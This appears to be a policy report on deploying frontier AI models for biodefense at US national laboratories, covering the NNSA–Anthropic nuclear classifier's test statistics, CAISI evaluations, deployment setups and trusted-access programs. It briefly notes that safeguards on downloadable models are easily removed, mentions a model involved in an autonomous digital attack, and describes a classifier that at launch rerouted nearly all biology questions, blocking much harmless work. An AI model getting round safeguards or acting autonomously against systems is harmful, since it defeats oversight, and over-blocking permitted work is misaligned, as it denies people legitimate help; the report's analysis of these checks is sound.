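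After a year of testing, NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Because the underlying knowledge was secret, NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic then built a classifier from the list.

Anthropic and NNSA needed test conversations with known labels to check the classifier. NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' chats, so Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones, more than 300 in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA compared the classifier's labels with the correct ones, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

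Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

These figures imply that about 73 percent of the 300 prompts concerned weapons, because every mistake was a miss and a miss rate of 5.2 percent gave an overall error rate of 3.8 percent. That leaves roughly 80 harmless prompts. The classifier raised no false alarms on them, which is encouraging, but at the usual 95 percent confidence level its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.7 percent. Anthropic also doesn't state whether the final scores came from fresh prompts. If the partners had already used those prompts to refine the classifier, the scores probably overstate its accuracy.

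### What 96 percent accuracy would mean in use

When a classifier has a false-alarm rate of a few percent, most of the conversations it flags can be harmless, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is concerning. A million conversations then include 100 concerning ones and 999,900 harmless ones. If the classifier is 96 percent accurate on each group, it flags 96 of the concerning conversations and almost 40,000 of the harmless ones, or about 400 false alarms for each concerning conversation it finds.

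If most of the errors are misses, as they were in Anthropic's test, the number of false alarms can fall to almost zero. The table uses the same million conversations and changes only the errors.

| Assumed errors | Concerning conversations found | Harmless conversations flagged | False alarms per true find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of each group | 96 of 100 | About 40,000 | About 400 |
| 5.2% missed, 3.7% of harmless ones flagged (the upper limit from 80 prompts) | 95 of 100 | About 37,000 | About 390 |
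| 5.2% missed, 0.1% of harmless ones flagged | 95 of 100 | About 1,000 | About 11 |
| 5.2% missed, no harmless ones flagged | 95 of 100 | 0 | 0 |

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier is usable. On the same million conversations, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99 percent accurate. An agency judging a classifier should ask for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and should check that the false-alarm rate was measured on a large sample of ordinary traffic. To show with 95 percent confidence that the classifier flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations, testers would have to run it on about 30,000 of them without a false alarm.

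The nuclear classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. It flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarizes flagged conversations and reviews them together, correctly identified these as discussions of the news. A second check like this can make a classifier usable even if it produces many false alarms. If the check cleared 99 of every 100, the 400 false alarms in the example would fall to 4.

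The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. These are good signs, but the company published no counts from real traffic, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table is most accurate.

### Whether the method would carry over to biology

Anthropic presented the nuclear work as a model for other areas of national security and planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The procedure should carry over to biology. Government specialists can write the indicators, and a company can generate artificial prompts from them, without the government sharing secrets or the company sharing user data. Anthropic already put biological classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 to block a narrow range of harmful information.

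The subject matter is a bigger obstacle because so much of biology is dual-use, as Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind stresses in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). NNSA's indicators had to separate questions about weapons from questions about subjects such as energy and medicine, most of which are plainly different. A fair test in biology would have to include questions from vaccine designers and outbreak investigators, which may look just like an attacker's.

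A chemistry benchmark gives some evidence of how hard this is. Scale AI, an American company, worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. One Scale researcher gives the example of how to synthesize a protein. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The models and the experts differed considerably on how serious the questions were, and the models usually answered even when they had recognized a question as dual-use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A classifier built for the job might do better than these general models, but experts would still need to decide which questions it should flag.

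False alarms would also do more harm in biology. Anthropic says it uses the nuclear classifier for monitoring, so a false alarm mostly takes up review time, but a false alarm from a biological classifier that blocks answers interrupts someone's research. Context may also help less. A group of chats about the news looks harmless when a reviewer reads them together, but chats about how a virus escapes antibodies stay ambiguous until the reviewer knows who is asking and why.

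A national laboratory could make a biological test much better by supplying harmless examples. Its vaccine and surveillance teams know which of their everyday questions sound most alarming. Unlike general traffic, a few thousand of these questions would show the false-alarm rate among the people a biodefense partnership is supposed to help.

### What CAISI and its task force test

The government specialists who would have to write the indicators for biology work in several departments. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force brings many of them together under CAISI. It began in November 2024 with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories, and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.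 Members develop tests and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming in areas including chemical and biological security, nuclear security and cybersecurity.

CAISI has good access to frontier models, which the AI Action Plan put it in charge of testing for national security risks. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with its predecessor in August 2024, and CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets evaluators see capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

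By October 2026, the government had renamed the center CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes a chemical and biological team that runs evaluations, builds benchmarks and studies how well models predict and design biological molecules. The center also hires outside specialists, including the contractor Signature Science, which is to advise it on testing general models and specialized chemical or biological ones before release.

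Little of this biological work has led to public findings about named models. One exception concerns GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI keeps the questions private. It scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave detailed but wrong answers would appear dangerous.

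The finding therefore concerns GLM-5.2's safeguards and doesn't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon. It is also a limited measure of those safeguards, because users can alter a model they run themselves. RAND found that removing the safeguards from several such models was easy and cheap. The assessment also compares the models on general science questions, including some in biology, but reports no test of weapons-related biological ability.

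SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, has published that kind of test without a government laboratory. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's limited release in June 2026, with the company's biological filters switched off. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model was highly capable on all of the group's biology benchmarks and set new records on three. SecureBio measured ability and CAISI measured willingness to answer, but neither measured what a person could do at the bench with the model's help.

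CAISI may also be publishing less than before. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, on the news site HeadTopics, reports that the center has released none of its regular assessments since August 2026, has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year. The article is thinly sourced, and some work has clearly continued, since DualChem came out in October and the draft guidance on uplift in November.

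Laboratories that belong to TRAINS may see results that the public does not. A biodefense agency outside TRAINS would benefit from settling, before testing begins, which findings it will receive and which it may publish. NNSA, for example, spent a year testing Claude, yet outsiders can examine only the classifier's scores.

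## Installing a frontier model at a national laboratory

A laboratory that adopts a frontier model must choose where to run it. Los Alamos put the weights of an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer, Sandia set up its own instance of ChatGPT in Microsoft's cloud, and Livermore bought accounts on Anthropic's business service. The choice determines what data researchers can enter, who can read what they type, and how long they wait for a newer model. It also affects the biological safeguards, because only some are built into the model.

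A laboratory that runs a model's weights on its own machine also gets the refusals the model learned in training. Classifiers usually run as separate programs, so the laboratory has them only if the developer supplies them or the laboratory builds them. A developer that runs the service itself can update its classifiers for every customer at once, while a laboratory running its own copy keeps the old version until someone installs a new one. Account checks depend on whoever manages the accounts.

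### OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer

Los Alamos opened its Venado supercomputer in April 2024. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it around 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator, so it can run both physical simulations and large AI models. Under the agreement of January 30, 2025, OpenAI was to install o1 or another "o-series" model on Venado for the three NNSA laboratories to share. These reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer. OpenAI's figure of about 15,000 scientists covers all the national laboratories, most of which have no part in Venado.

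Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft would deploy the model together, and OpenAI called Microsoft its preferred partner for AI computing infrastructure. Neither account explains what Microsoft would do on a machine that another company had built. When Los Alamos announced in August that the model was running, it credited Nvidia and OpenAI but did not mention Microsoft. A laboratory that copies the arrangement should get each company's duties in writing, especially for maintaining the software that runs the model, because anyone who repairs it on a classified network will need a security clearance.

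*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article, describes an OpenAI representative arriving at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, according to the passage that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had released o3 to its customers only a month earlier, so the laboratory received a current model.

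Accounts differ on when Venado moved to a classified network, though the dates are consistent if the move took several months. In January, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said that Venado would move. By May 8, the move was under way, according to the laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). On August 28, the laboratory said that Venado had moved "earlier this year". Keating puts the move in August and says that scientists had first used the system for a wide range of research. If Keating is right, researchers had o3 for open science for a short time before Venado switched to classified work.

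In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on Venado. NNSA (2025) published almost the same text but wrote "o-series" instead of "o3". No one appears to have publicly named another model on the machine since. OpenAI's update of December 2025 refers only to "advanced reasoning models", and Keating was still writing about o3 in April 2026. Los Alamos may have installed a newer model without saying so, because it has little reason to announce upgrades to a classified system. If it hasn't, its scientists are using a model from early 2025 for their most sensitive work. A team offered time on Venado should ask which model it will get.

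Los Alamos has a copy of the weights on its own machine, Venado, so it can run o3 without OpenAI's servers, but it doesn't own the model. A license presumably limits what the laboratory may do with it, but the partners haven't published one or said whether encryption leaves OpenAI any control over the files. OpenAI normally detects misuse on its own servers, but on Venado it would have to rely on reports from the laboratory or on cleared staff at the site.

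OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. It is unclear from the wording whether those researchers would carry out the review or only advise. The promise appears in a passage about reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons, and OpenAI did not extend it to biology. The August statements from Los Alamos and NNSA don't mention the review, so it can only be described as announced.

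Even a thorough reviewer who approves a project to study how toxins spread won't see what the scientists later ask the model. To catch a change of purpose, someone at the laboratory would need to read the logs and know enough biology to recognize the change.

### What Venado offers a biologist

The January announcements listed two biological aims: new ways to treat and prevent disease, and better detection of natural and man-made threats. By August, Los Alamos was describing the biological work as "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", alongside research on how plutonium ages. In AI, "guardrails" usually means safeguards on a model, so the laboratory may have meant testing AI systems for biological danger, which is useful but different from detecting outbreaks or designing vaccines.

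Los Alamos also credits Venado with breakthroughs in "DNA and disease treatment" during its first year. That year ended at about the time the briefcases arrived, so the results are evidence about the supercomputer, not o3. The laboratory says scientists across the national laboratories use OpenAI models for hundreds of applications. The examples it gave in January were energy, new materials and quantum algorithms.

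A classified network suits only part of biodefense work. Analysts who assess what a hostile state might do with a pathogen may need secret intelligence, and they could put it into the model on Venado. But most disease surveillance and vaccine design is unclassified, and much of it involves universities, hospitals and companies whose staff lack clearances. These partners can't use the machine, and Los Alamos would have to check any results before sharing them. A biodefense team therefore has good reason to want a classified installation for its secret work and a more open system for the rest.

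In August 2025, Los Alamos was also planning an AI supercomputer for basic scientific research, due in 2026. In July 2026, NNSA (2026) presented plans for two systems at the laboratory, Mission and Vision, both from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia. Biologists would find it easier to share a machine for basic research with outside partners, provided that a developer agrees to put a frontier model on it.

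### Models on a government-approved cloud

A laboratory can instead use a model on a cloud service that has passed a government security review. For unclassified data, the main review is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which has low, moderate and high levels based on how much harm a breach could do. FedRAMP High is for the most sensitive unclassified data, such as some health and emergency-service records. The review covers the security of the service, not whether the model's answers are right or which biological questions it refuses.

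In May 2024, Sandia National Laboratories set up its own instance of ChatGPT instead of just buying a corporate license. The instance runs in Sandia's own section of Microsoft's Azure cloud, where employees could ask sensitive unclassified questions. The laboratory's *SandiaAI chat* describes Sandia as the first in the nuclear weapons complex to give its staff a separate instance of a large language model. In this arrangement, the weights stay in the provider's data centers, but the customer manages its own users and can keep their conversations apart from those of other customers.

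Some clouds also handle classified work. In early 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network, but only through the cloud. The company would keep control of its "safety stack" (the classifiers and other protections around the model), run and update the classifiers itself, and send engineers with clearances. OpenAI said it was not providing models without guardrails, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*.

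OpenAI argued that its limits on the Pentagon's use of its models were easier to enforce because the models would run only in the cloud. Those limits concern mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but the same reasoning applies to biology. If it is correct, OpenAI has less control over the copy of o3 at Los Alamos than over the models it serves to the Pentagon. This matters for biology despite o3's age, because OpenAI strengthened its biological safeguards in July 2025, after the weights had reached Los Alamos, and the laboratory would have needed another delivery to get the new safeguards.

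Government customers don't always want the full set of safeguards. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, a request revealed by a public records lawsuit. The request isn't evidence of what OpenAI supplied, but it illustrates why a contract should name the refusals the customer wants removed, since a vaccine team that needs to discuss immune escape doesn't need a model that refuses nothing.

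New models can now reach approved clouds soon after release, though these clouds used to have a reputation for old models. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that by August 4, 2026, federal agencies could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which had FedRAMP authorization. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had entered limited release in June. Faster access leaves a laboratory less time for its own checks, and these models reached government users only weeks after one of them had been involved in an autonomous digital attack.

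### Claude accounts at Lawrence Livermore

Livermore took the simplest route by subscribing to Claude for Enterprise, Anthropic's service for organizations. In July 2025 it extended the service from a pilot to the whole laboratory. About 10,000 staff could then use Claude, but Anthropic did not say how many did. About 3,200 employees had seen what the model could do at an event that March.

Anthropic names five kinds of work that Claude supports at Livermore: computational biology, emergency response, fusion energy, advanced manufacturing and code for supercomputers. It also mentions nuclear deterrence. In computational biology, teams process large sets of simulation data for biosecurity research and try to detect biological threats faster. In emergency response, Claude helps staff analyze data at Livermore's National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center, which analyzes dangerous nuclear,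 radiological, chemical and biological releases into the air. The list shows where Anthropic expected Claude to be useful, but it includes no biological results.

At first, staff at Livermore could not use Claude with unclassified data that requires FedRAMP High protection. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* reports that the lab was waiting for a version of Claude that met that standard. That version had not yet received approval, and Anthropic did not say whether an agency was sponsoring it. Even FedRAMP High would not allow classified data, so when Anthropic's announcement describes collaboration among teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects", it can't mean that staff could enter classified data into Claude.

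Livermore's administrators can check the audit logs to see who has used the service, and role-based access could keep employees out of biological projects they don't work on. Anthropic also lists end-to-end encryption, which protects a question in transit, but the text ordinarily has to be decrypted before a model can process it. The contract therefore has to specify how long Anthropic keeps the conversations and when its staff may look at them.

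The announcement mentions no exemption from biological safeguards. Without one, a Livermore biologist using Claude Opus 4 would have faced the same biological classifiers as any other business customer. This restriction is a weakness of ordinary accounts for biodefense. It may matter little for summarizing outbreak reports or writing analysis software, probably the most common uses, but it could block the work on dangerous agents that a national laboratory is best suited to do. Livermore has since gained access to GPT-Rosalind through a separate arrangement with OpenAI.

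It is also unclear how much of the 2025 deployment remains. In March 2026, after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

### Choosing where the model runs

The laboratories have not published their contract terms on logs or safeguards, so the table's entries on those subjects are inferences from how such systems normally work. The distinction between the cloud and enterprise accounts is also less clear than it was, because ChatGPT Enterprise, an ordinary business product, now has government authorization.

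| | Laboratory's own classified computer | Government-approved cloud | Ordinary enterprise accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | o3 on Venado | Sandia's ChatGPT on Azure | Claude at Livermore |
| Who holds the weights | The laboratory has a copy | The developer or its cloud provider | The developer or its cloud provider |
| Data that staff may enter | Classified data, up to the level of the network | Sensitive unclassified data, up to the level of the approval; classified data only on a classified cloud | Less sensitive data, as the laboratory's own rules allow |
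| Who can see the logs | The laboratory; the developer only by agreement | The laboratory, and the provider or developer as the contract allows | The laboratory's administrators, and the developer as the contract allows |
| How soon new models arrive | When someone delivers and approves new weights | Within weeks, in the case of GPT-5.6 | Usually soon after release |
| Biological safeguards | Refusals from training; classifiers only if someone installs them | Refusals, plus classifiers that the developer can update | The same safeguards as for other business customers, unless the contract changes them |

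CSIS considers unreleased model weights a high-value target for foreign spies, because a rival that steals them can develop its own models faster. Each laboratory that holds a copy is another place to protect. Isolation from the internet helps, but CSIS notes that isolated networks can still be attacked and that the unclassified systems around them are easier to enter.

A laboratory that uses a model through a cloud or enterprise account has no weights to guard, but a thief with a stolen credential may be able to get into the account. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has collected sensitive data using compromised cloud accounts and stolen API keys (the codes that let one program call another). A biodefense team that sends its data to an outside service should restrict which accounts can reach its pathogen data and replace its keys regularly.

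CSIS also warns that if hackers break into a nuclear laboratory to steal commercial AI secrets, the government might mistake them for spies preparing an attack on nuclear systems and respond far more forcefully than the theft deserved. Biologists who don't need secret data can avoid adding to this risk by keeping their model away from systems near the weapons program.

For most biodefense work, an approved cloud looks like the best choice. It accepts sensitive unclassified data, and the developer can keep the model and its classifiers up to date. But the developer or the government can end the service, while a local copy can keep working for as long as the license allows.

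Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes far longer. Los Alamos may face the same difficulty if it replaces its model. One person Keating interviewed about Venado described overwhelming demand and was surprised at how quickly people came to depend on the model.

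### The AI Jam of February 2025

Before the large deployments, scientists tried several models on problems from their own fields at the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam. More than 1,000 scientists took part at nine laboratories, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). Anthropic provided Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released that week. The tasks included searching the literature, proposing hypotheses, planning experiments, writing code and analyzing results.

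Problems from a scientist's own work are a better test than general exam questions, because the scientist knows where the difficulty lies. But neither company reports scores or identifies which problems came from biology, so outsiders can't tell how well the models did in that field. Before choosing a supplier, a biodefense team could repeat the exercise with a few temporary accounts and a set of unclassified problems, and count the useful answers and the refusals.

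### What the Genesis Mission agreements commit anyone to

On December 18, 2025, the Energy Department announced that 24 organizations had signed memoranda of understanding for the Genesis Mission. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, along with cloud companies and chipmakers. To be listed, an organization needed only to have answered a request for information or to have an active project with the department, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025).

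A memorandum of understanding states in writing what the parties intend to do together. It usually creates no enforceable duty to supply, buy or pay for a product. Individual clauses, such as those on confidentiality, can still be binding, and this depends more on their wording than on the document's title. Signatories could also negotiate their own text. FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push* reports that the chief executive of Radical AI, a New York company that runs a robotic laboratory, said the company "went back and forth" with the Energy Department to fit the memorandum to its work.

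OpenAI describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and coordinating work. A separate follow-on agreement is to define and govern each project. By this account, the memorandum does not oblige OpenAI to provide a particular model or the department to use one, so a laboratory can't plan a research program around it. Before spending money on staff or software, the laboratory would need a follow-on agreement that specifies the model, the permitted data and who keeps the logs.

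The department set one useful condition, that the mission's products be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should not depend on one kind of computing system. If follow-on agreements keep this condition, a laboratory that builds a tool for tracking outbreaks should find it easier to move the tool to another supplier.

Anthropic's plans are more detailed, though tentatively worded. The company hopes to offer Energy Department researchers Claude and a team of engineers. The engineers could connect Claude to scientific instruments and build AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In biology, the plans cover threat detection, early warning of pandemics and faster drug development. The energy plans are to speed up permits and support nuclear research. Anthropic also wants Claude to draw on fifty years of the department's research.

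If a laboratory connected Claude to a machine that handles samples, Claude could act on a bad idea itself, rather than only suggest it to a biologist. The laboratory would also have to decide which actions need a person's approval, and record the commands Claude sends to the machine as well as the conversation.

Some of the data from fifty years of research may be safe to read one document at a time but dangerous when a model combines it. The government plans to build a cloud for scientific data, and CSIS recommends verifying every user's identity and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. The same measures would be sensible for pathogen data.

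### Biology among the other purposes

Biology is a small part of most of these agreements. The table lists it separately from the other purposes the parties gave. The Genesis entries are announcements, while the other entries describe models that people have used.

| Date | Model | Place | Users | Stated biological purpose | Other stated purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | ChatGPT, in a separate instance | Sandia, through Azure | Sandia employees | None specific | Sensitive unclassified questions |
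| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI models and others | Nine national laboratories | More than 1,000 scientists | None specific | Trying models on research problems |
| July 2025 | Claude for Enterprise | Livermore | About 10,000 staff with access | Biosecurity research, threat detection, response to biological releases | Nuclear deterrence, fusion, materials, software |
| By August 2025 | OpenAI o3 | Venado, at Los Alamos | Researchers from three NNSA laboratories | Guardrails against biological threats; earlier, disease treatment and threat detection | Plutonium aging, energy, cybersecurity, basic science |
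| December 2025 (announced) | Claude, version not named | Potentially all 17 laboratories | Energy Department researchers | Pandemic warning, threat detection, drug development | Energy permits, nuclear technology, use of past research |
| December 2025 (announced) | OpenAI models, not named | Left to follow-on agreements | Left to follow-on agreements | Faster progress in biology, in general terms | Fusion, physical sciences, advanced computing |

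Google and xAI have signed on to the Genesis Mission, but the Energy Department's announcement lists only their names, with no model, laboratory or biological project. Other suppliers have more specific projects, mostly in energy. Microsoft worked with Idaho and Argonne national laboratories on a test in which AI turned a safety analysis into a 208-page application for a nuclear license. The department says this took one day instead of four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. Amazon Web Services is also developing AI tools with the Idaho laboratory.

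NVIDIA, which supplied Venado's chips, lists biology and healthcare design among the subjects of the wider effort. The priorities it lists for its own memorandum are mostly in industry and the physical sciences, including robotics, fission, fusion and quantum computing.

The Genesis Mission's first projects have the same emphasis. Of the 26 challenges the Department of Energy set in early 2026, more than a third concerned the nuclear industry. Scoles (2026), in *Genesis is sold as AI for science*, finds that the first public challenges pointed toward nuclear weapons, although the department emphasized scientific discovery. In July, the department announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners and the first projects it had selected (Department of Energy, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects, mainly on fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according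 to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026).

A biodefense group at either laboratory therefore can't count on getting a model through the mission. It may do better to share an installation that its colleagues in physics or energy already use, and to negotiate separately for the data permissions and biological access that those colleagues don't need.

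## Applying for models with fewer biological restrictions

A biodefense team with an ordinary account faces the same biological safeguards as the general public. To work with fewer safeguards, the team has to apply to the developer, which will ask who the team's members are, where they work and what they plan to do. OpenAI and Anthropic both take such applications. The benefit depends on the team's subject, because safeguards on the public models can block far more in virology than in everyday medicine.

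### What Fable blocks

Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions when it came out in June 2026. If a classifier detects a restricted request, a less capable model (Opus 5, as of August) answers instead, which Anthropic calls a "fallback". The launch quickly drew a backlash from AI researchers who learned of the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

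Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision by arguing that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give an attacker abilities not available elsewhere. It also gives examples of dual-use work. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the scientists who developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, isolated toxic parts of snake venom. Building a precise classifier would have taken weeks or months more, so Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad one and refined it later.

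Anthropic released the refined classifier on August 7. Before retraining it, the company rewrote the rules from which it learns, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts to comment. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, so most of the requests that the old one diverted must have been ones that Anthropic now considers harmless. Anthropic gives no figure for how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses.

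The change mostly helps patients, students and clinicians, who can now ask Fable about symptoms or test results with far fewer interruptions. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus. Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The change will therefore probably do little for vaccine designers.

### OpenAI's routes

OpenAI's least demanding route covers its mainline models, which it offers to all customers. Organizations apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and the person who fills in the form must show that they belong to the organization and are authorized to act for it. The research must fit the organization's mission. OpenAI may ask for more documents before or after approval.

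The organization also ticks on the form which security measures it has in place. The options include channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the program. OpenAI may or may not check these declarations, but a false one is a material breach of contract.

Approval covers only the activities described in the application. Vaccine and countermeasure development, public health work, genomics and biosecurity can all qualify. A team that expects its work to change during an outbreak can avoid needing a new approval at that point by describing its emergency tasks when it first applies.

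OpenAI is more specific about what approval unlocks in a related offer, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Under the program, models give approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still refuse to help with weaponization or other acute risks. The program is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, and they must request an application through their account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. It's unclear how the program relates to the newer form, so an institution with an account representative can ask which one applies.

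The terms for mainline models favor OpenAI. It can suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund, which implies that the customer pays. The customer must report any suspected misuse, unauthorized access or breach of the terms within 24 hours. OpenAI can change the terms by posting a new version, which the customer accepts by continuing to use the program.

The customer must also cover OpenAI's losses if a third party makes a claim because someone used the access in violation of the terms. Government entities are exempt if the law forbids them to accept such a clause. The exemption may not cover a national laboratory, since a contractor usually runs it. The laboratory's lawyers should settle that before anyone signs.

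The next step up is GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-sciences model. OpenAI directs organizations that need its "most bio-capable models" to a separate application. A team that already has trusted access to the mainline models should expect another review and possibly different contract terms. Customers presumably pay for GPT-Rosalind too, because OpenAI presents free access as a special form of support.

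That support comes through Rosalind Biodefense, which OpenAI announced in May 2026. OpenAI sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind and helps developers launch tools for tasks such as modeling epidemics, detecting outbreaks early or screening DNA orders. Universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated teams and companies with a public mission can apply from any country if their project has a clear public benefit. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds software that screens DNA orders based on what the sequence would do.

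OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how much use the sponsorship covers or how long it lasts. A small developer that builds a product around GPT-Rosalind should find out what it will pay when the sponsorship ends, much as the British government needs to know what happens when its lab's credits run out.

Public agencies have their own route, Government Trusted Access, for selected US and allied partners with approved public health or biodefense missions. These partners could use GPT-Rosalind for outbreak planning, diagnostics or countermeasures. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) says the route has already opened and will focus on bounded tasks, authorized users, strong data protection and expert review of scientific results. It doesn't say which countries count as allied, what an agency has to submit or who pays. Under all its trusted access arrangements, OpenAI can narrow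 or revoke access as circumstances change.

GPT-Rosalind, Rosalind Biodefense and Government Trusted Access all provide access to the same model. An agency that chooses the government route may get better data protection or more support, but nothing OpenAI has announced suggests that the agency's copy of GPT-Rosalind would refuse fewer requests. If a project depends on particular dual-use answers, the agency should test whether the model gives them during the application, with OpenAI's agreement, instead of relying on the program's name.

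### What OpenAI's biodefense plan commits it to

Government Trusted Access is part of *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, the action plan OpenAI published in June 2026. The plan has five actions but no deadlines, budgets or numerical targets. The table lists a promise as a commitment if an outsider could later tell whether OpenAI had kept it, and as an aim otherwise.

| Action | What OpenAI plans to do | What an outsider could check | Commitment or aim |
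|---|---|---|---|
| Equip defenders through trusted access | Run Rosalind Biodefense and Government Trusted Access, with user controls and monitoring | Whether the programs are running, and which partners have joined, if they disclose it | Commitment |
| Accelerate medical countermeasures | Help expert teams move from scientific questions to tested treatments | Little, since the plan names no disease, number of projects or date | Aim |
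| Build early warning systems | Support teams that look for threats in genomic, clinical, farm and environmental data | Little, since the plan lists only "potential applications" | Aim |
| Strengthen diagnostics, preparedness and response | Support planning, modeling and better protection such as cleaner air | Whether partners hold exercises and measure readiness, though the plan says only that the work "can include" them | Aim |
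| Measure impact, risk and resilience | Share findings and keep giving independent evaluators access | Whether findings appear, and whether outside groups still get to test the models | Commitment, though OpenAI decides what is too sensitive to publish |

OpenAI also lists five "commitments", which largely repeat the actions in more general words. It promises to strengthen resilience, expand access, develop safeguards, work with capable institutions and share evidence. The promise on access is the easiest to overrate, because OpenAI says it "will ensure" that advanced capabilities are available to trusted defenders, but it decides who is trusted and can withdraw access later.

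OpenAI's plan relies heavily on governments to choose the priority threats, strengthen manufacturing and pay for places to test the tools. This makes sense because a software company can't produce vaccines, but it also means that OpenAI and its partners can blame each other if countermeasures don't arrive faster. An agency that joins should write down who is responsible for each step.

The plan is more useful as a guide for applicants. OpenAI will give priority to projects that have a clearly defensive or public purpose, that are small enough to evaluate and that experts will check against real results. A proposal to test whether GPT-Rosalind helps a team rank antibody candidates faster would fit well, but a request to modernize an entire laboratory would be too large to evaluate. The plan also excludes dangerous gain-of-function research from approved uses.

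OpenAI deserves some credit for committing, under the fifth action, to evaluation that covers harm as well as benefit and distinguishes promising demonstrations from validated progress. Agencies can hold OpenAI to this standard when they negotiate what it will publish.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's main route is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers more permissive biological safeguards on Mythos and on its Opus and Sonnet models. On Mythos 5.1, all other safeguards stay in place, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026). Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August. At that stage, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, and Anthropic was working with the government to extend access in the US and abroad.

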